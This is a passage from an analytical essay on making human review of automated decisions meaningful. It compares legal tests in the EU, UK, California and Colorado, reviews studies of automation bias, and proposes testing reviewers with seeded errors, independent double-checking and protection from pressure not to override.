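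If the software is covered and the decision goes against an applicant, the employer has 30 days to explain the software's role. An applicant who asks for human review should get confirmation within 10 days and a result within 45, and AI may not assist in that review. The ban on AI makes the review more independent, but it could also rule out useful software, such as a program that searches a long file for a missing payslip.

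Nobody knows yet how these rules will work. As of early December, they had been adopted but were not final. In a challenge by the AI company xAI, a court had also suspended enforcement until two weeks after the judge's decision. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and organizations have 60 days to correct a violation.

### The tests side by side

| Legal test | Authority | Competence | Information | Time | Influence on the outcome |
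|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | Can change the decision | Competent to change it | Considers all relevant data | Not mentioned | Reviewer must actually influence the result |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Can reverse the output or stop the system | Necessary competence and training | Can understand the system's limits and output | Not mentioned | Can disregard the output and stay aware of automation bias |
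| UK Article 22A | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Involvement must be "meaningful", taking account of profiling |
| British duty to inquire | Not specified | Not specified | Takes reasonable steps to obtain relevant facts | Not specified | Official must answer the right question |
| California privacy regulations | Can make or change the decision | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Analyses the output and other relevant information | Not mentioned | Can act on her own analysis |
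| Colorado, human review after a decision | Can approve, modify or override | Trained to conduct the review | Primary evidence and an account of the output | 45 days to finish, with no minimum per case | Must not default to the output |
| Colorado, rebutting the presumption | Can conduct her own review | Expertise in the subject | Substantial information besides the output | Time reasonably necessary | A decision that departs from the output counts as evidence |

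Authority is the easiest property to require of a reviewer, but probably the least informative about how well she will do the job. The bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied were free to override the algorithm, and most of them made its results worse. Training has a similar limitation, since a reviewer can earn a certificate by attending a course and still be unable to spot an error.

Requirements about information are stronger because they address a known cause of failure. The Allegheny County call screeners could resist wrong scores partly because they could look up records the software had lost. Time matters too, since reviewers can't use evidence they have no time to read. Only Colorado's rules mention time directly, and their phrase "reasonably necessary" leaves the employer to work out how long a proper review takes. An employer could find out by timing careful reviewers on a sample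 of past files.

### No law sets a pass mark

None of these laws sets a minimum catch rate for reviewers or a maximum error rate for the software they review, though they do set figures for deadlines, revenue thresholds and maximum fines. The AI Act requires two people to verify certain biometric matches but doesn't specify how accurate they must be. Its Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which developers must state in the instructions, but it sets no minimum figure.

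In a 2025 briefing, the EDPS defined human oversight as meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions. Applying this definition would require measuring that improvement. The EDPS does not intend the briefing to interpret the law, so a company that falls short of the definition does not by itself fail a legal test.

The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same reviewer. Suppose a caseworker has full authority, a week's training, the complete file and half an hour per claim. She thinks hard about each case and doesn't defer to the software. She would probably satisfy every test in the table. But suppose the software gets 5% of claims wrong, and she corrects 10% of its errors and wrongly changes 3% of its correct decisions. She then raises the error rate to 7.35%, so her involvement isn't meaningful by the EDPS definition.

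The two standards can also conflict in the other direction. An untrained temporary clerk might phone every refused claimant, ask where the deposit came from and pass the good answers to a manager. If that corrected half of the wrongful refusals and introduced almost no new errors, it would be excellent oversight by the EDPS definition, but the clerk wouldn't qualify as a reviewer in Colorado.

One reason for the difference is that the legal tests have to work for a single case. The woman with the loan can complain that her reviewer never saw the bank statement, and a court can check. She can't prove that the agency's reviewers make decisions worse on average, and even if she could, her own reviewer might have been much better than the average. Improvement is measured over many cases, so it is more useful to a regulator deciding whether the agency should be allowed to rely on review.

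### Flexible standards or numbers

The first argument for flexible standards is that these laws cover many kinds of decisions. Colorado's law applies to schools, employers, landlords, lenders, insurers, hospitals and benefits offices. A sensible error limit for insurance claims might be far too high for surgery. In hiring, there is often no agreed answer to score decisions against, because nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have performed.

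A fixed catch rate would also be a poor test by itself, because a reviewer who reversed every decision would catch every error. Even with a sensible reviewer, the right rate depends on the software's error rate, so a statute that required a 40% catch rate would need amending whenever the software improved.

Measuring the share of errors that reviewers catch also costs money, and a small employer would have too few errors to estimate it. An employer that rejects 40 applicants a year using software that is wrong 2% of the time makes, on average, less than one such mistake a year. Businesses already object to the cost of Colorado's rules, which do not require this measurement. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complains in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the state has published no quantitative estimate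 of compliance costs, and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the duty to comply.

But vague standards create problems for businesses too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* asks for "objective indicators" of when a person has kept meaningful involvement. It suggests the authority to review relevant information, to consider other factors, and to approve, modify or reject a recommendation. A company can write all of these powers into a job description, but having them doesn't show whether the reviewer ever uses them, or uses them well.

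The main argument for counting reviewers' errors is that such a standard is harder to meet with paperwork alone. If a law covers only the reviewer's qualities, such as her training, an organization can comply by keeping good records, and organizations with the best lawyers will do this best. Counting errors would also reveal harm done by a conscientious reviewer whose notes would give nobody reason to suspect her.

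Legislatures can set error limits. The 6% threshold for payment errors in the US food benefit is workable because officials already audit a sample of cases every year against detailed rules about income. Agencies that also make many similar decisions and have a way to establish the right answer could most easily meet a numerical standard for reviewers. A small employer choosing between candidates would find it hardest, because it makes few such decisions and has no clear way to establish which choice was right.

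So the better choice depends on who is applying the test. For an individual's complaint, the test should be whether the reviewer had the evidence, the authority and the time, because a complainant can prove these. When a large agency or bank defends its software by pointing to its reviewers, the law could also require a count of the errors they correct and the errors they add. A regulator could wait to set a pass mark for each kind of decision until it has seen what good reviewers achieve. In Britain, ministers have the power to define meaningful involvement by regulation, which might allow this without a new Act of Parliament.

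## Testing whether a reviewer is competent

Somebody has to test reviewers before a regulator can set a pass mark for them. The test should reproduce the conditions in which capable people miss errors, or it will make reviewers look better than they are.

### Why capable people miss errors

Experience gives only partial protection against automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested mammogram ratings, which the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The effect could be smaller in practice, because the suggestions were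 wrong far more often than a hospital's software would be and no patient depended on the answers.

People can also become less careful when a machine flags nothing. In a small study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers looked for cancers that an AI had missed. They found 71% when working alone and 39% when working with the AI.

The total harm may still be small if the machine is seldom wrong. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), 0.6% of observations became less accurate after the pathologist saw the AI's answer, and in 0.2% the pathologist clearly adopted its mistake. But these are shares of all observations, so they don't measure how often pathologists rejected the AI's answer when it was wrong.

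Rare errors are hard to find even without advice from a machine. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in a simulated baggage search, cutting the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate, and that trained radiologists and security officers are also susceptible to this effect. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when targets are rare, people find fewer of them, raise fewer false alarms and clear bags faster. They want stronger evidence before they intervene. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* found that people also struggle to notice rare errors by software. In one of its experiments, participants who noticed fewer errors overestimated the software's accuracy, which would give them even less reason to look for errors.

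Short review times leave people unable to use the evidence they have. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles, research attorneys spend about four minutes on each request for a default judgment, which a court can grant when somebody doesn't respond to a lawsuit over a debt. They have more than a dozen requirements to check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined 92 of these requests. The court had granted every one, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. Law students given up to ten minutes per case rejected the request in 8 of 11 reviews of defective cases. They also had a checklist and fresh training, so the extra time may explain only part of the difference.

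Reviewers may also know too little about the machine. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anybody evaluated it independently. Researchers then checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez notes that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't easily notice a pattern like this.

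Finally, people may lose skill if a machine does the work for them. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They looked only at colonoscopies done without the AI, in the three months before and after its introduction. According to Sánchez, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But the study wasn't randomized, so the patients in the two periods may have differed.

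A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before, 26.7% with the AI and 27.2% afterwards. The inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI. Afterwards it was 36.3%, which was not significantly different from their starting rate once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors.

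The Norwegian results are too imprecise to show whether the doctors lost skill. For the experienced doctors, they are compatible with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The AI also made little difference to those doctors while it was on, so they may never have come to depend on it. An agency therefore can't know in advance whether its caseworkers will lose their skills, and should test them without the software from time to time.

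### Which standard fits which purpose

A reviewer can meet one standard of competence and fail another. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries answered exam-style questions alone, then could change their answers after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

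The published counts imply that the AI alone was right 87.5% of the time. The physicians, who were suitable reviewers by professional qualification, ended up with the right answer in 34% of the cases the AI got wrong and a wrong answer in 10% of those it got right. Reviewers with those rates would reduce errors only if the AI were wrong more than about 24% of the time, and it was wrong 12.5% of the time. They might do better with real patients, whom they could examine.

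A qualification shows that someone has studied the subject and, in many fields, that a professional body can discipline them. That makes it a suitable requirement when the purpose of review is to make someone answerable for a decision, such as whether to take a child into care. But a qualification is weak evidence that the reviewer will notice a machine's mistakes. In the mid-Atlantic bail study, for example, a law degree didn't predict which judges would improve on the algorithm.

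An agency could also hold reviewers to the standard of an ordinary competent decision-maker, and test them by comparing their unaided decisions with those of trained colleagues. This standard suits anyone who must decide a case afresh, for example on appeal or when the software breaks down. The software's accuracy matters less here because the person isn't relying on its answer.

Requiring reviewers to be more accurate than the software makes sense only when the agency is choosing one of them to decide alone. This test would exclude the caseworker in the earlier example, who got 12% of claims wrong by herself. The software got 5% wrong, and she improved on its results by intervening only on strong evidence. As software improves, fewer people could pass the test.

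A reviewer meant to reduce errors must be able to tell the machine's wrong outputs from its right ones, and the pass mark must depend on how often the machine is wrong. The physicians were over three times as likely to reject the AI's answer when it was wrong as when it was right, but the AI was right so often that they still added errors.

Some jobs require more than one of these standards. A social worker who reviews software's recommendations about children might need a qualification so that she can answer for the decision, and a good test result so that her review improves it.

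### A test with seeded errors

Suppose a caseworker reviews software that gets 5% of benefit claims wrong, according to a recent random audit. To test her, the agency first has her decide 200 past claims without seeing the software's answers. Auditors have already established the correct answer to each. If she gets 24 wrong, or 12%, and her trained colleagues do about the same, she is competent to decide claims on her own. The agency can repeat this part of the test later to see whether she is out of practice.

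Over the next few months, the agency mixes another 2,000 past claims into her ordinary work, including 100 that the software decided wrongly (the seeded errors). This 5% error rate matches the rate in her live cases. If the software were wrong on half the test claims, she would probably catch a larger share of the errors than she does normally, because errors are easier to find when they are common.

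The reviewer knows that the agency tests its reviewers but doesn't know which claims are tests. She has her usual time and records, and if she phones the claimant, a tester answers using what the auditors learned from the real claimant. The agency's computer system stops her decisions on test claims from taking effect.

She catches 45 of the 100 seeded errors, a catch rate of 45% (95% confidence interval 36% to 55%). She also wrongly changes 19 of the 1,900 correct decisions, a false override rate of 1% (0.6% to 1.6%). At a machine error rate of 5%, the break-even catch rate is 19 times the false override rate. For her that is 19%, and her catch rate is well above it.

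To allow for luck, the agency sets a stricter pass mark. It subtracts the errors she added from those she removed, and requires the whole 95% confidence interval for the result to be above zero:

(45 − 19) ± 1.96 × √(100 × 0.45 × 0.55 + 1,900 × 0.01 × 0.99) = 26 ± 13

The interval runs from 13 to 39, so she passes. This pass mark treats both kinds of mistake as equally harmful and leaves out the cost of her time.

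Suppose an update cuts the software's error rate to 2%. If she still corrected errors and introduced new ones at the same rates, she would remove about 18 errors from 2,000 claims and add about 20, so she would no longer pass. The agency looks at the errors she missed and finds that in many of them the software had counted a loan as income. It trains her to recognize these cases, goes through the correct decisions she changed, and tests her again on new claims.

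| Test on 2,000 claims | Wrong decisions | Errors caught | Correct decisions spoiled | Net errors removed (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software 5% wrong | 100 | 45 | 19 | 26 (13 to 39) | Pass |
| Software 2% wrong, same rates | 40 | 18 | 20 | −2 (−12 to 9) | Retrain |
| Software 2% wrong, after training | 40 | 26 | 10 | 16 (7 to 25) | Pass |

The agency should limit the number of retests. A reviewer who removes exactly as many errors as she adds has about a 2.5% chance of passing any one test by luck, but about a 12% chance of passing at least one of five tests.

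Reviewing 2,000 test claims at six minutes each would take a reviewer 200 hours. An agency with 20 reviewers could instead give each of them 100 claims and combine the results. That would show whether the reviewers as a group do more good than harm, but not which of them need training.

### Tests in use and tests proposed

Airports already run a test like this. Software called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener finds out whether they spotted it, and the airport records their hit rate, the share of these images they detect. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before returning to work, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Hit rates are usually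 between 80% and 90%.

The hit rate ignores false alarms, which *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* lists among the possible outcomes of a screener's decision. A benefits agency that uses the airports' method needs to count false alarms too, because a needless override can cost a claimant money.

*Human review*, part of the AI guidance from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists a related exercise, "mystery shopping", as an option for organizations to consider. Testers supply deliberately misleading information, apparently to find out whether the reviewer will disagree with the AI. The ICO gives no rate or pass mark for these tests. Its main recommendations include a test plan that states the sample size and target accuracy, a log of overrides with reasons, and a manageable caseload for each reviewer.

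While the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, an article in The Parliament Magazine argued that the Act should require a randomized trial of human oversight as part of each high-risk system's pre-sale checks. The trial would show whether people can use the system's advice when it is good and ignore or correct it when it is poor. If the system had biases that reviewers couldn't prevent, nobody should use it in its current form. The economist Johannes Walter also called for empirical tests in a policy brief summarized in ZEW's *Human Oversight of AI Done Right*.

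Article 14 of the final Act doesn't require such a trial. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect compliance checks to fall between checklists and experiments. A checklist might cover whether an employer has told overseers about automation bias, which the employer could do with a single slide. An experiment would show whether overseers catch errors, but it takes money and expertise, and someone has to decide whether to repeat it after each software update or change of staff. They suggest using experiments when a checklist doesn't give a clear answer.

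Developers and agencies could reasonably share the testing. A developer can run a trial before sale to show that people can oversee the system. But the volunteers in the trial may have more time than an agency's caseworkers, so the agency still needs to test its own staff with seeded errors.

### How override rates and time per case mislead

The default-judgment experiment shows how judging reviewers by override rates or speed can mislead managers. Worledge and colleagues had 66 law students review debt cases, some of them with an AI assistant that gave a recommendation on whether each of seven requirements was met. Of 204 requests, students without the assistant rejected about 43 for the most serious kind of defect, and students with it rejected about 26. Students with the assistant rejected 9 of the 11 defective requests, compared with 8 for students without it, and about half as many of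 the sound ones. A manager who saw only the totals might wrongly conclude that the assistant had made the students complacent.

The students with the assistant were also faster, saving 12.8 seconds per requirement, or about a minute and a half per case. Judging reviewers by how long they spent on each file would have favoured the students without the assistant, who made more mistakes.

Managers can use very short review times to decide whose work to check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment on people overseeing AI agents, those who found a hidden defect tended to have spent longer on the task. And if a file takes at least three minutes to read, a caseworker who approves it in 20 seconds can't have read it. But managers should judge reviewers by the errors they correct and introduce.

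### What makes reviewers better

Across all seven requirements, the assistant raised the students' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points. The gains were largest where students had to search many pages for a fact. For example, they made 62% fewer errors when checking the balance of the debt. The assistant quoted the relevant passages and linked them to the original documents, so students could check an answer faster than they could find it themselves. This probably matters because, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify.

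The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and on six of the seven requirements they were slightly more accurate with the assistant than the assistant was alone. But when checking for the most serious defects, even with its help, they rejected about 17 sound requests while stopping nine bad ones. Their review is worthwhile only if wrongly granting a judgment does at least about twice as much harm as wrongly rejecting a request. Without the assistant, the harm would have to be more than four times as great. A court might well accept that a wrongful judgment does twice as much harm, since it can cost somebody part of their wages. Court staff, who have more experience but less time than the students, might get different results.

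Citations can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, some physicians started with the right answer and then saw a wrong one from the AI. They kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when none of the AI's sources seemed to support its answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. A test for reviewers who use an AI that cites sources should therefore include wrong answers with convincing citations.

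General training about AI is not a dependable remedy. In another trial that Sánchez describes, 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of such training, yet those given advice containing deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those given sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat. Simple warnings may help too. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias, though the participants were not medical experts and the medical task was simulated.

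Feedback on a reviewer's own mistakes seems more promising. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports tests of seven ways to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was giving them short periods in which targets were common and they learned whether they had been right. It also increased false alarms, so an agency that tries this should track how often its reviewers wrongly override decisions.

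The extra alertness may also fade quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people dealt with 12 of 24 hidden defects when the AI had visibly failed on the previous task, but with only 1 of 11 when it had done one task correctly in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an annual training day with a few striking examples won't keep reviewers alert for long.

Reviewers also need work that holds their interest. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses. The researchers didn't measure whether this caught more errors, so an agency should compare the two approaches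 in a seeded test before adopting either.

### Objections to seeded errors

Seeded cases may be unrealistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 airport screeners rate 600 projected threats, and the screeners judged about a third of them unrealistic. Some weapons seemed to pass through other objects, and others were in places where no terrorist would put them. These unrealistic threats are probably easier to spot than real ones, so hit rates likely overstate how many real threats screeners would find. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, because those who detect more projected threats also do better in a separate certification test. An agency can avoid much of the problem by seeding mistakes its software actually made. If some seeded errors are still too easy, failing the test is stronger evidence about a reviewer than passing it.

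Reviewers may also learn to recognize test cases, for instance by noticing that the payslips are two years old. The agency can check for this by comparing a reviewer's catch rate on seeded errors with her catch rate on real ones, which it can estimate by auditing a random sample of the files she has reviewed. If she catches 80% of the seeded errors but only 30% of the real ones, she is probably recognizing the tests, or the tests are too easy. If she knows that tests exist but can't identify them, she has a reason to check every file carefully.

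The hardest objection to answer is that the agency can seed only the kinds of error it knows about. If nobody had noticed that the software counts loans as income, the test would contain no such cases, and a reviewer could pass while approving every refusal this error caused. Random audits and successful appeals can reveal new kinds of error, which the agency should then add to the test. But testing individual reviewers won't reveal errors that don't show up in a single file, such as the higher income requirement for foreign applicants in the earlier example.

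## Making the reviewer independent

A reviewer who is good at finding errors may still let them through. She may see the software's answer before she has formed her own, her manager may penalize her for disagreeing with it, or she may be checking a decision she made herself. So she needs to be independent of the software's answer, the organization's incentives and whoever made the first decision. An agency can provide one of these without the others. For example, it could hide the software's answer from a caseworker and still expect her to clear 300 files a day.

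### Two people and a machine, judging separately

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions hides its model's risk rating from the staff who check flagged requests for benefit advances. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a more elaborate arrangement called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI each decide the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands; if not, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie.

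The researchers compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which an AI advises one person who makes the final decision. They used 10 existing datasets containing over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people on tasks such as detecting skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting rearrests. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled estimate of 4.45 points (95% interval 3.7 to 5.3).

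The researchers only simulated the tree, however. They took answers that people had given without AI and calculated what each possible pair of people would have decided together with the AI. A caseworker might take less care knowing that a colleague will settle any disagreement, and these data can't show whether that happens.

Suppose each person is right with probability h and the AI with probability a. If their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by another more likely, then:

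accuracy of the tree = h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

The first term covers cases that the first person and the AI both get right. The other two cover disagreements, which end well only if the tie-breaker is right. For a person who receives advice, the formula is:

accuracy with advice = h × a + h × (1 − a) × r + (1 − h) × a × u

Here r is the share of wrong advice that she rejects when it contradicts her own correct answer, and u is the share of correct advice that she adopts when her own answer is wrong. The formula assumes that she never changes her mind when the AI agrees with her. Averaged across the datasets, r was 80% and u was only 34%. With a person who is right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time, 100 cases would turn out like this:

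| First answers | Cases | Right with the tree | Right with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Person right, AI wrong | 14 | 9.8 | 11.2 |
| Person wrong, AI right | 24 | 16.8 | 8.2 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 82.6 | 75.4 |

The tree does better than the AI would alone, and the person with advice does worse. The tree overturns the AI only if two people independently reach the opposite answer, so it corrects 49% of the AI's errors and overturns 9% of its correct decisions. The person with advice corrects 56% of the errors but overturns about 20% of the correct decisions. In this example, the tree's whole advantage comes from overturning fewer of the AI's correct decisions.

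The tree also has a limit, which follows from the same formula. It improves on the AI alone only if:

[h / (1 − h)]² > a / (1 − a)

People who are right 70% of the time can improve an AI only if the AI is right less than about 84% of the time. To improve an AI that is right 98% of the time, each person would have to be right more than 87.5% of the time when working alone.

### When people and machines make the same mistakes

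Those figures are too optimistic, because people and machines often get the same cases wrong. A harmless mole that looks like a melanoma may mislead both the AI and the second dermatologist. In the data that Berger and colleagues used, tie-breakers agreed with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and the first person was wrong. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, they rejected its answer only 47% of the time. Replacing the example's 70% with these rates lowers the tree's accuracy from 82.6% to 79.6%, slightly below the AI's.

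Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, measure this overlap with the *error correlation*, written ρ. It is the correlation, across cases, between whether the person is wrong and whether the machine is wrong. At zero, knowing that the machine got a case wrong tells you nothing about whether the person did. At one, they are wrong on exactly the same cases. If e is the machine error rate and w is the person's, then:

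both wrong = e × w + ρ × √[e(1 − e) × w(1 − w)]

disagreements = e + w − 2 × both wrong

If the AI is wrong in 20% of cases and the person in 30%, with no correlation between their errors, they are both wrong in 6% of cases and disagree in 38%. If the correlation is 0.3, they are both wrong in 11.5% and disagree in 27%. The tree would need fewer tie-breakers, but nearly twice as many errors would never reach one. With the tie-breaking rates from the real data, the tree's accuracy would be 78.6%. That is four points better than advice, but an agency would do better to let this AI decide alone, with 80% accuracy.

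The error over the borrowed R700 is shared in this way, so the first caseworker would probably agree with the software and no second caseworker would look at the claim. A phone call to the claimant could help, but hiding the software's decision can't when everyone relies on the same incomplete file.

### What the tree costs and where it fails

The first person has to decide every case from the beginning, and a second person has to decide the disagreements. These made up 22% of cases in a task about book reviews and 49% in one about fake hotel reviews. At those rates, an agency would need 122 to 149 human decisions for every 100 cases, compared with 100 if one person received advice. An agency that bought software to save staff time could limit the extra work by using the tree only for the doubtful cases that selective review picks out.

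The tie-breaker's skill also matters. In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, the weakest third gained the most from the tree, 8 percentage points over advice, while the strongest third gained 1.9. Pairing a weak first judge with a strong tie-breaker raised the gain to 17 points. With a weak tie-breaker, the tree did slightly worse than advice, regardless of who judged first. An agency with a few excellent caseworkers should probably reserve them for breaking ties.

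Berger and colleagues also compared the tree with advice accompanied by an explanation, such as highlighted words or similar examples. The tree was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. For dermatologists, adding explanations to plain advice did not improve accuracy, while the tree improved it by three points.

All three losses came from the fake hotel reviews. On that task, people working alone were right 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. By the formula, a tree made up of such people would be right about 69% of the time, far less often than if they had accepted every AI suggestion.

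### When disagreeing is risky

A caseworker who has formed her own view still has to be willing to act on it. Poland's system for profiling job seekers, which ran from 2014 to 2019, shows how working conditions can discourage this. Job centres in almost 350 towns and cities used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could apply for. The software scored each person on 24 pieces of information, most of which a clerk collected in an interview by choosing from fixed answers. It put around 30% of people in the group furthest from work, for whom the job centres had little to offer.

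Clerks could change the profiling result, but early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* show that they did so in just under one case in 100, and a later study put the figure below 4%. They let most results stand even though, in an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed.

AlgorithmWatch attributes the low figure mostly to lack of time, but also to clerks' fear of how their supervisors would react if someone later questioned a decision. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the software recorded each override and required the clerk to type in a justification. Job seekers had no right to challenge the result, so a clerk who accepted a wrong profile was unlikely to hear about it again.

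The override figures don't show how many profiles were wrong. The ministry had adjusted the formula to divide the unemployed in planned proportions, at first 20–60–20, so a person's profile depended partly on how much help the state wanted to pay for. The figures also leave out some of the clerks' resistance, because some clerks influenced the result through the answers they entered. That may have helped the unemployed person, but it would have left false data in the file and hidden the disagreement from anyone auditing the system.

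Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that research on oversight has focused on the limits of human thinking and neglected the setting in which people work. The Polish study identifies policy, the organization, professional practice and technology as influences on oversight. The setting matters when choosing a remedy, because training clerks to notice errors would have done little for those who were afraid to correct them.

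Fear of blame could strongly discourage a reviewer from overriding the software. Suppose a caseworker expects nine times as much blame for a wrong override as for wrongly agreeing with the software. To minimize blame, she will override only when she is more than 90% sure that the software is wrong. But if a wrongful refusal does ten times as much harm as a wrongful award, she should reverse any refusal that has more than about a 9% chance of being wrong. When the chance is between 9% and 90%, the claimant is denied the money because of how the agency assigns blame.

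Quotas can limit overrides even if no reviewer is afraid to make them. Suppose a caseworker must finish 100 files in a working day of seven and a half hours. Approving the software's answer takes four minutes, and changing it takes 14, because she has to phone the claimant and write down her reasons. If she approved everything, she would have 50 minutes left, which is enough for five overrides. So she can override at most 5% of the files, even on a day when the software gets 10% wrong.

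The EDPS adds that reviewers may hold back because they feel unqualified to question a complex system, or because they worry that the system will turn out to be right. It also gives an example of outsiders who didn't have to fear an employer but still lacked power. In 2020 the British exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardize school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no authority to change the algorithm. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review it, Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

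An agency can remove much of this pressure. It can give reviewers credit for the extra time an override takes, and ask for written reasons for every override and for a random sample of approvals. Supervisors can judge both kinds of mistake by whether the reviewer's decision was reasonable on the evidence she had. A manager whose budget depends on refusals should not assess her performance. The agency also shouldn't set a target for overrides, because a reviewer who was short of it would have a reason to change correct decisions.

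### A second person who starts afresh

Someone who refused a claim has a reason to defend that refusal when the claimant appeals. A different caseworker doesn't, but she may still adopt her colleague's conclusion if she reads it first. The agency could hide the earlier reasons until she has written down her own answer, then ask her to explain any difference. It could also assign appeals at random, so that a manager can't send the awkward ones to the reviewer who overturns the fewest decisions.

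A new reviewer isn't enough if the evidence stays the same. South Africa's grant appeals only repeated the software's check, so even a tribunal with no loyalty to the agency would have refused the woman with the loan.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a second reviewer for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. An organization may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If EU or national lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate, they can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do some of the worst damage.

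A second checker adds less protection the more the two checkers' errors are correlated. Suppose each checker wrongly accepts 30% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will accept 9%. With a correlation of 0.5, both will accept 19.5%, and with a correlation of one, the second checker adds nothing. The correlation may well be high, because the software picks out faces that resemble the wanted person, and a close resemblance will probably fool both checkers.

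When two checkers confirm a match separately, neither can copy the other, but both still know that the software has proposed a match. A police force could reduce the influence of that knowledge by asking each checker to compare the wanted person with several similar faces, without marking the software's choice.

The two-person rule also makes the opposite mistake, rejecting a true match, more common. If each checker wrongly rejects 5% of true matches and their errors are independent, the organization will lose almost 10% of them. That loss is acceptable if acting on a match means stopping somebody in the street, but requiring two people to agree before a benefits office can pay a claim would be harmful.

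### Informed as well as independent

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for an AI bill and a new regulator. It also states that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". As Crick summarizes the committee's view, a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output.

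This is a recommendation and not yet law. The government had two months to reply, and the campaign group Privacy International says in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed without any commitments.

The committee's standard concerns the reviewer's thinking, which nobody can judge from a signed form. An agency could test it with past claims. It would show half its reviewers a file in which the software recommends payment, and the other half the same file with a recommendation to refuse. If 30% of the first group refuse and 60% of the second do, switching the recommendation raises the refusal rate by 30 percentage points. The recommendation would probably influence reviewers who know nothing about the case even more, which is one reason to require that reviewers also be informed.

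It is reasonable for a reviewer's judgment to shift somewhat toward the recommendation of accurate software, because that recommendation is evidence about the right answer. Hiding the recommendation would prevent any shift, but critics can fairly object that it leaves the reviewer less informed.

### Does hiding the answer waste information?

The hybrid confirmation tree counts the AI's answer as one vote, so a person doesn't have to decide how much weight to give it in each case. People in the datasets were poor at deciding that. For advice to work as well as the tree in the worked example, they would have to adopt 64% of the correct advice that contradicted them, up from 34%, while still rejecting 80% of the wrong advice. Their sensitivity, the ability to tell good advice from bad, would have to rise from about 0.4 standard deviations to 1.2.

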